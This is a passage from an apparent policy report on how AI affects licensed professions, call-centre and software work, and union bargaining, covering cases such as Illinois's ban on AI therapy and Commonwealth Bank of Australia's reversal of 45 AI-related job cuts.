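Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. But a state waiver cannot suspend federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app might count as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for it.

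### Lawyers: who may give advice and who may own the firm

American states generally forbid non-lawyers from advising people on their particular legal problems. Nearly all also bar non-lawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees. A software company therefore cannot get around the ban on giving advice by buying a law firm and having its lawyers supervise the software. The ownership rule also makes it harder for law firms to raise money from investors to build software themselves.

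DoNotPay, which advertised itself as a robot lawyer, planned to have AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. It dropped the plan in 2023 after officials of state bars, the bodies that regulate lawyers, warned of prosecution for unlicensed legal work. The company later paid $193,000 to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, which said the company had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer. The complaint supports the view that customers needed protection, but it came from a consumer agency enforcing rules on honest advertising, which apply to every business whether or not its work requires a licence.

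England and Wales have looser rules. Only a few legal activities, such as conducting a court case, require authorisation, and anyone may give general legal advice. Outside investors have been able to own law firms since 2012. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm built around AI that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The client approves each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable for its mistakes. When it opened, the firm charged £2 for a reminder letter, far too little to cover a solicitor's time writing one.

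Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership of law firms in 2021 and had licensed more than 100 firms with outside owners by 2025, including one owned by the accounting company KPMG. Utah began a trial with similar freedoms in 2020. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2022) found that lawyers were still central to most of the new businesses in both states. The study came out just before ChatGPT, so it shows how firms used the new freedom before software could write a passable letter.

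Lawyers under the old rules have also adopted AI quickly. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share using it rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Ownership rules do not seem to hold back lawyers' own use of AI. They probably have more effect on cheap services for people who would otherwise go without a lawyer, like Garfield's customers. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare how many people got legal help from software in Arizona and in similar states, before and after language models became good enough to provide it.

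A licence also gives courts someone to punish. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers have continued to make this mistake, so the threat of a fine doesn't guarantee careful checking. But a client who takes bad advice directly from a chatbot may have no one to hold responsible.

### Therapists: a ban on therapy by AI

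In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for notes from recorded sessions. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or decide on treatment without their review. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

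The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which represents many therapists, campaigned for the law. When the state announced it, officials said openly, as few supporters of a licensing law do, that it would protect patients from unqualified AI products and also protect the jobs of qualified providers.

Other states have focused more on what companies tell their users. Nevada's law of June 2025 forbids companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but limits their use of personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. In October 2025 California banned AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is behind them, in a law sponsored by the state's medical association and a large health workers' union. A separate California law requires companion chatbots to have a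 procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

These laws have the most effect on companies that call their product therapy. Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash, its therapy app, in Illinois, but people there can still describe a panic attack to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as a therapist. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) found that 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 5 million people, had used AI for mental health advice. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week.

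The ban may therefore push people from specialised tools to general ones. Some specialised tools have evidence to support them. Heinz and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with mental health problems or at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Researchers also monitored the conversations for danger. But many people who turn to a chatbot also have no other help available. Illinois could have required trials and monitoring of this kind instead of a licensed human in every conversation.

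General chatbots carry serious risks, as lawsuits over users' suicides allege. The Illinois law does little to reduce these risks because it regulates an occupation, and general chatbots are not presented as practising one.

### Protection for the public or for incomes?

Licensing can protect patients who cannot judge a doctor's skill, but it can also keep out cheaper competitors. Evidence on both effects comes from nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe. Some American states let them work independently and others require a doctor to supervise them, so researchers can compare the results.

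*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) found that tighter restrictions on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%. The restrictions also lowered nurse practitioners' pay and raised doctors' pay, but made no detectable difference to infant deaths or malpractice insurance premiums, which are fairly crude measures of quality. In a randomised trial, which gives more direct evidence on safety, Mundinger and colleagues (2000) assigned 1,316 patients in New York to a nurse practitioner or a doctor with the same authority, and found similar health in the two groups after six months.

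*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) found a different result in emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It compared patients who arrived when more or fewer nurse practitioners happened to be on duty. Being treated by a nurse practitioner rather than a doctor lengthened the average stay by 11% and raised preventable hospital admissions by 20%. Yet a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time.

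These studies suggest that restrictions on routine care mostly protect doctors' incomes, while restrictions on urgent and complex care do more to protect patients. They also show that a licence is a rough guide to how well an individual performs. Renewing a stable prescription is much closer to the routine care in the trial than to emergency department work, which supports Utah's decision to start with renewals.

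Direct testing suits software better than it suits nurse practitioners, whose skills vary. Every copy of a program is the same, so results from 1,000 patients are a good guide to how it will perform on the next 1,000. But a fault affects every patient at once, and the supplier can change the program overnight. An approval based on testing would have to apply to a specific version and require new checks after a major update.

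A licence for humans has no comparable way to adjust when AI improves. If software became safer than doctors at renewing prescriptions, a rule requiring a doctor's signature would still add the same cost to each renewal. The rule would then harm the health of patients who can't afford that cost or can't get an appointment. The medical board's objection is still reasonable while doctors have access to blood tests and the software doesn't.

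### Fewer people under the same licence

A licence reserves certain decisions for the people who hold it, but it doesn't protect a set number of jobs. In a hypothetical law firm, one partner supervises four junior lawyers, who spend half their time on research and first drafts. If AI cuts the time for this work by 60%, it frees the equivalent of 1.2 full-time posts, so the firm can do the same work with three juniors. The partner still reads and signs everything, as the rules require, and keeps the money saved on the fourth junior's salary.

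All five lawyers held the same licence, but it protected only the partner's role, because the partner could also do any task reserved for licensed lawyers that the fourth junior did. Paralegals and the assistants who type up doctors' notes are more exposed, because much of their work requires no licence. By contrast, California's limit on patients per hospital nurse protects a number of posts.

Health workers at Kaiser Permanente bargained for a say in how AI changes their work, but a junior lawyer at a private firm usually has neither a union nor a staffing rule. The profession's regulators have little reason to act on that lawyer's behalf, because the public still gets advice from a qualified person.

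The loss of junior posts could weaken the protection a licence is supposed to give. Lawyers learn to spot a bad draft by writing drafts and having them corrected. If firms hire three juniors instead of four for ten years, they will have a quarter fewer people with that experience to promote. Those who remain could charge more for their signatures, which would give lawmakers a stronger reason to let software work without them.

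## Call centres and software teams: the same tools with and without organised workers

Call-centre agents and software engineers need no licence, so an employer can give their work to a program as soon as one is good enough. Most have no union either, though workers at Australia's big banks do. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia restored 45 customer service jobs that it had cut a month earlier after installing a voice bot. The union called this a victory for its members, while much of the technology press treated it as a warning about unreliable AI.

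### Did the union or the bot save the 45 jobs?

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's voice bot, which went live in June 2025, asks callers what they need and passes them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union, which represents roughly 22,000 people, that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of the bot, as American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports. According to ITPro, the union said no employer had told it of job cuts due to AI before.

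The bank justified the cuts by saying that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but that reduction does not obviously support cutting 45 jobs. The bank's contact centre takes about 50,000 phone calls a day, according to *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026), and Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the centre has 2,400 staff. If calls come in seven days a week, that is about 146 calls per employee per week, so 2,000 calls are the work of about 14 people. This estimate is rough because the two figures are about a year apart and the bot may also shorten the calls it passes on.

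Staff said calls were in fact rising. Managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national labour tribunal. The bank gave way before the next hearing, due on 25 August. It had spent three weeks reviewing the jobs, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, and let the 45 people choose between staying, moving to another post and leaving with a payment.

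The bank's explanation does not mention the union. The bank told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant". The second admission matters because, under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, has consulted staff as their agreement requires, and has no reasonable way to redeploy them. Otherwise, a dismissed worker can claim unfair dismissal. The bank also conceded that calls had risen, according to an Australian Financial Review report cited by the Augusta-Margaret River Times. The Commission never ruled on the 45 jobs, because the bank backed down first.

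The bank still needed the staff because the bot performed poorly. If the bot had cut calls by a fifth, the union could have delayed the redundancies and argued over their terms, but it probably would not have stopped them. The union's challenge explains when the bank reversed the cuts. The bank was already paying overtime when it announced them, so it had the information to see its mistake, but it acted only when it was about to have to defend itself. Klarna and IBM also took staff back after replacing people with AI, so firms can discover such errors on their own, but they tend to do so after the people have gone.

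The bank kept the bot. The union saved jobs that the bank, by its own reasoning, should not have cut, which is different from keeping out a tool that works.

Two related disputes show how much influence the tribunal had. The Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues* reports that the bank kept 11 other jobs it had planned to cut. A larger dispute concerned 283 jobs that the bank cut in June 2025, initially denying that it was replacing any of them overseas. The Commission told it to check, and the bank found that its Indian operation was duplicating at least two of the roles. Those two were under 1% of the jobs cut. *These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny* (Robbie, 2025) reports that the Commission found the bank had not been fully transparent and, as its remedy, recommended that the bank review its procedures with the union. The bank replied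 that most of the work in those two jobs was already being done in India.

### What the bank did next

The bank's tools improved quickly. By mid-2026 it had a new customer service platform, built with Microsoft, that handled more than two million conversations a month. According to Tarre, the messaging service resolved 84.6% of self-service conversations in May 2026 without sending the customer elsewhere. That figure excludes phone calls and messages that go straight to a person, so some reports were wrong to say that the service resolved nine in ten of all customer conversations.

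In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the bank had cut hundreds of chat jobs at Nutun, an outsourcing company near Johannesburg, as AI took over the work. One person familiar with the operation told Bloomberg that this would save tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Brunskill's *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg*. The bank said it had meanwhile added more than 140 jobs at its Australian call centres. Australia's Fair Work Act generally doesn't require companies to consult contractors or pay them redundancy, according to People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* (2026).

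One bank restored 45 jobs held by organised employees and, a year later, removed hundreds held by contractors. On wages alone it should have preferred the reverse, since an Australian employee presumably costs far more than a South African contractor. Worker power is one likely reason, but other differences may also have mattered. The AI of 2026 was better than the bot of 2025, and written chats are easier to automate than phone calls. In any country, a bank can also shrink an outsourcing contract more easily than it can dismiss its own staff.

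The bank also cut jobs in Australia, about 300 early in 2026 and then about 120 more. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports that 43 of those 120 were at its subsidiary Bankwest, where automation directly affected only six. In July the bank announced another 276 cuts, which it attributed to automated workflows, reorganisation and merged teams. The union noticed advertisements for similar jobs in India and lodged a formal dispute, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA accused of using fake redundancies to offshore more Australian jobs* (2026). The bank denied the accusation. It cut another 172 technology jobs in September. The union's count of job cuts for the year passed 1,000, although the bank says more than 500 of the people affected moved to other roles there, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh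 job cuts* (2026).

Since September 2025, Australia's four largest banks have cut, or are due to cut, about 6,000 jobs, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). ANZ accounts for 3,500 of these, including about 1,000 contractors. Nobody has published a breakdown of how many of the 6,000 cuts were due to AI, offshoring or other causes. Employers and a union campaigning against both AI and offshoring each have a reason to blur these causes.

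There is little sign so far that staff have shared in any gains. Commonwealth Bank made a record profit of A$11 billion in its last financial year, but bank profits depend much more on interest rates than on chatbots, so this is poor evidence of how much the bank has gained from AI. In talks on a new agreement, the union asked for 5% a year. It says the bank offered either no guaranteed rise or 2.5% in total over three years. The offer shows that a union able to reverse 45 redundancies may still be too weak to win a pay rise that keeps up with prices.

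### Call centres with few unions

Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The fall began in rich countries. In the Philippines, where unions in the industry are rare, employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025 to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, while big American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. The industry's association in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

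The two trends are compatible. Suppose an American company with 1,000 agents gives 40% of its customers' questions to AI and moves the rest of the work to Manila. It cuts 1,000 jobs in the United States and creates 600 in the Philippines, so global employment falls by 400 while the Philippine industry grows. AI may also make the move easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly". An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%.

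However, job growth in the Philippines has slowed. Doubling in nine years requires growth of about 8% a year, while adding 60,000 workers to a base of almost 2 million is growth of about 3%. The association counts back-office work as well as calls, and it has an interest in reporting good news.

Wages explain the difference between the two countries better than unions do, because most call-centre staff in both have no union. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best study of an AI assistant in such a setting, followed 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced a tool that suggests replies. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced resolved about 30% more. The firm could therefore have handled the same number of problems with 13% fewer agents. The employer needed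 nobody's consent to introduce the tool, and the study did not establish whether agents' pay rose with their output.

### Software engineers: fast adoption and fewer beginners

Software engineers adopted AI faster than workers in almost any other occupation. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, and about half of professional developers used them every day. By late 2026, AI was writing much of the code at many software companies. Hardly any American software engineers had a union that could ask for notice, a trial period or a promise about jobs.

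Established engineers have not needed a union so far, because their skills are scarce and an employer that treats them badly may lose them. People looking for a first job have no such leverage. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held up. Pay changed much less. Employers seem to have responded by hiring fewer beginners at roughly the same salary, rather than by cutting the pay of existing staff.

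Advertisements for software jobs began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could explain part of the decline. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, therefore compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not, across about 285,000 American companies. Six quarters after adoption, the adopters employed nearly 8% fewer junior staff relative to the others. Most of the gap came from slower hiring, which a notice period or a dismissal rule would not have prevented. The study identified adopters by their advertisements for people to integrate AI. These firms were reorganising around the technology and may have had other plans for their staff as well.

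It is less clear who received the gains. A developer who finishes a week's work in four days may get Friday off, a bigger workload or a smaller team, and no public statistics record which. The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where collective agreements cover around four in five employees. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, including software developers and customer support staff, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that users saved about 3% of their working time on average. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than about 2%. They estimated that only 3 to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher pay.

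If AI saves 3% of working time and 5% of that saving is passed on in pay, someone who earns $80,000 would get an extra $120 a year. Danish unions had therefore not won their members a visible share of the gains by the end of 2024, but the gains were still small, and many Danish developers negotiate their own pay. The coding tools of 2026 save far more time, so repeating the study today would be a much better test of what strong bargaining can win.

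### Is code simply easier to check?

A rival explanation for fast adoption in software, unrelated to unions, is that engineers can often check the AI's work in minutes by running tests. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and AI drafts it in two minutes. If checking takes ten minutes, as it might for code with good automatic tests, the engineer saves 48 minutes. A lawyer who needs 45 minutes to check a memo that would also take an hour to write saves 13.

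Comparing occupations within one country helps to separate the two explanations, because national labour law and the general strength of unions are the same for everyone. In an earlier Danish survey from the winter of 2023 to 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 79% of software developers had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of financial advisers. Developers therefore adopted it very quickly in one of the world's most organised countries, which counts against the idea that weak unions made adoption in software fast. The survey does not prove that checking is the reason, since developers are also more comfortable with new software, and financial advisers handle confidential data that their employers may not let them paste into a chatbot.

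Call centres support the same conclusion. Few American or Philippine agents have a union, yet companies have been slower to hand whole conversations to AI than to let it write code. It is hard to test automatically whether AI has solved an upset customer's problem, and the company may learn of a bad answer only when the customer leaves. Bad answers also lead to more calls.

But ease of checking cannot explain the terms on which employers adopt a tool, such as whether staff get notice, whether managers may use the tool's records to rank them, or whether the time saved leads to shorter working weeks. Danish employers also greatly increased chatbot use without requiring it. Where they encouraged staff to use chatbots, 83% did, compared with 47% where they did not.

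### The few agreements in technology and games

The best-known AI agreement at an American technology company covers about 300 quality assurance testers at ZeniMax, a group of video game studios that Microsoft owns. The testers belong to the CWA. Microsoft had promised to stay neutral when they organised, which made it much easier for them to form a union. In December 2023, ZeniMax agreed to notify the union when AI might affect its members' work and to bargain over the effects if the union asked. The company also committed to uses of AI that "augment human ingenuity", but an arbitrator would find that wording hard to enforce.

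Members ratified a full contract in June 2025 that included the AI terms and a 13.5% raise. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft announced about 9,000 job cuts across the company and cancelled a large online game at one of ZeniMax's studios. The AI terms did not apply to that decision because it was about which games to make, and the Hollywood contracts have the same gap.

Game performers also won AI terms in 2025, but only after a strike of nearly a year. Ordinary programmers have very few such terms. About 600 technology staff at The New York Times, including engineers and data analysts, won a first contract in December 2024 after a week-long strike. A comparison between them and non-union engineers who use the same coding tools at other publishers would be useful, but nobody has published one.

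### Going around organised workers

An employer that dislikes the terms of a union agreement can move the work to people the agreement does not cover. Commonwealth Bank has been growing in India for years, and its workforce there rose 21%, from 5,630 to 6,788, in the year to mid-2025, according to Robbie. The growth may not be an attempt to escape the union, because Indian engineers would be cheaper whatever the labour law. Workers at a Filipino call centre, a South African contractor or an Indian subsidiary can use the same AI as the staff in Sydney, but the union's agreement does not cover them.

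It is hard to measure how often firms move work because of a union, since they seldom admit it. The best evidence is American and predates AI. Wang and Young, in *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, used official workplace records to study union elections from 1981 to 2005. After a union won, workplaces lost jobs and were more likely to close. In manufacturing, the losses were much larger at firms with several sites, and employment at the firm's other sites rose after a union victory. This pattern is consistent with firms shifting production away from the union. The effect could be larger in software and phone work, which are easier to move than a factory, though office workers may also be harder to replace.

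Outsourcing within one country can take away pay that workers had bargained for in the same way. Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2017), in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure*, followed German cleaners, guards, canteen staff and drivers whose employers moved their jobs to a contractor. Their pay fell by 10 to 15% relative to that of similar workers who stayed in-house. They did the same work, often in the same building, so most of the lost pay was probably a worker rent.

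A start-up that uses AI for customer service from the first day has no existing work to move. If it undercuts an older rival, the rival's organised staff lose their jobs to competition. Nobody has counted the jobs lost this way because of AI, and counting them would be difficult, since the loss appears in the statistics as one company shrinking and another growing.

In 2025 two American senators, Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which targets one of these routes, offshoring. It would make companies give 120 days' notice before moving a call centre abroad, and tell callers where an agent is or that they are talking to AI. A company that moved the work could lose access to federal grants and loans. The bill would penalise companies for moving work abroad but would not strengthen the workers' own position, and it would do little to deter a company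 that uses no federal money.

### Few unions where AI can do the most

AI can do the most in occupations where American unions are weakest. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, call this the "Great Mismatch", according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026). Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the mid-2020s show that unions covered roughly 4% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations, 3% in sales, and 10% in office and administrative jobs, compared with more than a third in teaching and library work. In finance, between 1 and 2% of workers were union members.

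The mismatch is more an American pattern than a universal one. Australian bank staff have a union, and so do most Danish clerks. In the United States, it arose partly because unions grew in factories and government offices, while many professionals earned enough to see no need for one. More professionals may want a union if AI makes them easier to replace. But they would then be organising just as their leverage was falling, unlike the Pacific dockworkers, who made their deal before their leverage fell.

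### Making unions easier to form

The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to strengthen collective bargaining through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. An American employer that illegally dismisses someone for organising usually owes little more than the person's lost pay. The bill would add fines of up to $50,000 for each violation. If the employer and the union could not agree on a first contract within 90 days, the bill would also let either side ask for mediation. After another 30 days, the dispute could go to arbitrators, who could write the terms.

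Some of the bill's other provisions address the ways companies get around unions. It would treat more contractors as employees with the right to organise, and would make it easier to require a company to bargain when it controls the working conditions of another company's staff. If Nutun were an American company, it might then have had to bargain alongside the bank that hired it, but the bill would not require this of the South African company.

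A faster route to a first contract matters more for AI than for most subjects of bargaining. A 2022 Bloomberg Law analysis found that new American unions took an average of 465 days to reach a first contract. A company could adopt a coding agent and reorganise its teams around it long before then, so the union would be bargaining over changes already made.

The bill would do much less for people who are not trying to form a union. If union coverage among computer workers tripled, 88% would still not be covered. It is also unsettled whether an employer would have to bargain with a newly recognised union over adopting an AI tool or only over its effects. Opponents object that arbitrators who don't know the business would impose costs on it, and that many contractors prefer to remain independent. The first objection has some force for a software start-up, where a bad rule on tools could do lasting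 harm. But the Ontario hospital board's refusal to add an AI clause suggests that arbitrators are more likely to leave such a rule out than to impose one.

### Terms for a whole industry

The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that union membership alone is sometimes not enough and that industry-wide bargaining can help. The Roosevelt Institute also calls for industry standards, to give people without a union some leverage. Industry-wide bargaining could also make every employer pay the same charge for displacing workers, the option that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas overlooked.

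A standards board would be more realistic for most American industries. Lawmakers appoint representatives of employers and workers, who set minimum terms for all workers in the industry, unionised or not. California created such a council for large fast-food chains in 2023, in a law that also raised their minimum wage to $20 an hour from April 2024. A similar board for call centres could require 90 days' notice of a new AI system and severance pay for each displaced agent. It would have to require the same severance pay when a company moves jobs abroad, because a rule that covered only automation would make moving the work to Manila more attractive.

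Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Michael Reich, found that California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers raised pay without reducing employment. Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025) estimated that it reduced the state's fast-food employment by about 18,000 jobs, or 2.7%. The two groups disagree over which other restaurants make a fair comparison. A board's rule on AI would be more complicated than a wage floor, because it would have to define the systems it covers and keep the definition up to date.

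### What countries with industry-wide bargaining have found

Portugal provides unusually direct evidence of the drawbacks of industry-wide agreements. Its government often extends these agreements to firms that never signed them, at dates that vary by agreement. *30,000 Minimum Wages* (Martins, 2021) compared employment before and after these extensions. Employment in the affected industries fell by about 2% within four months, mostly because firms hired fewer people. The fall was at least a quarter larger in small firms. The extensions stopped rival firms from undercutting the agreed terms, but firms could still avoid those terms by using independent contractors, whom the agreements do not cover. The use of such contractors rose by more than 1%.

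How a country organises collective bargaining seems to matter as much as whether it has any. In *Negotiating Our Way Up* (2019), the OECD found that member countries where industries coordinate their wage deals had higher employment and less wage inequality than those where each firm bargains alone. Productivity tended to be lower under centralised systems that left firms little room to adjust. In Denmark and Sweden, industry agreements set a framework and employers and local representatives fill in the details, which suits a technology that changes every few months. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than the Portuguese study.

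Sweden also has a model in which the employer alone decides whether to adopt AI. Its job security councils, which unions and employers created by collective agreement in the 1970s, provide coaching and training to people who lose their jobs. The largest, TRR, covers private-sector office staff, and its member companies have long paid it about 0.3% of their payroll. A software firm with 100 employees on $100,000 each would pay $30,000 a year. The OECD's *Back to Work: Sweden* (2015) found that more than 85% of displaced Swedish workers had a new job within a year, though this was partly due to a strong labour market.

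Because every firm pays the same rate whether or not it dismisses anyone, the levy does not discourage so-so automation or slow the adoption of useful tools. It also spares small firms a large bill at a bad moment. Employers have accepted the levy for half a century, a record that most of the proposals in Washington lack. A person must normally have worked for the employer for at least a year to get the council's help, so the council has little to offer young developers whom software companies never hired.
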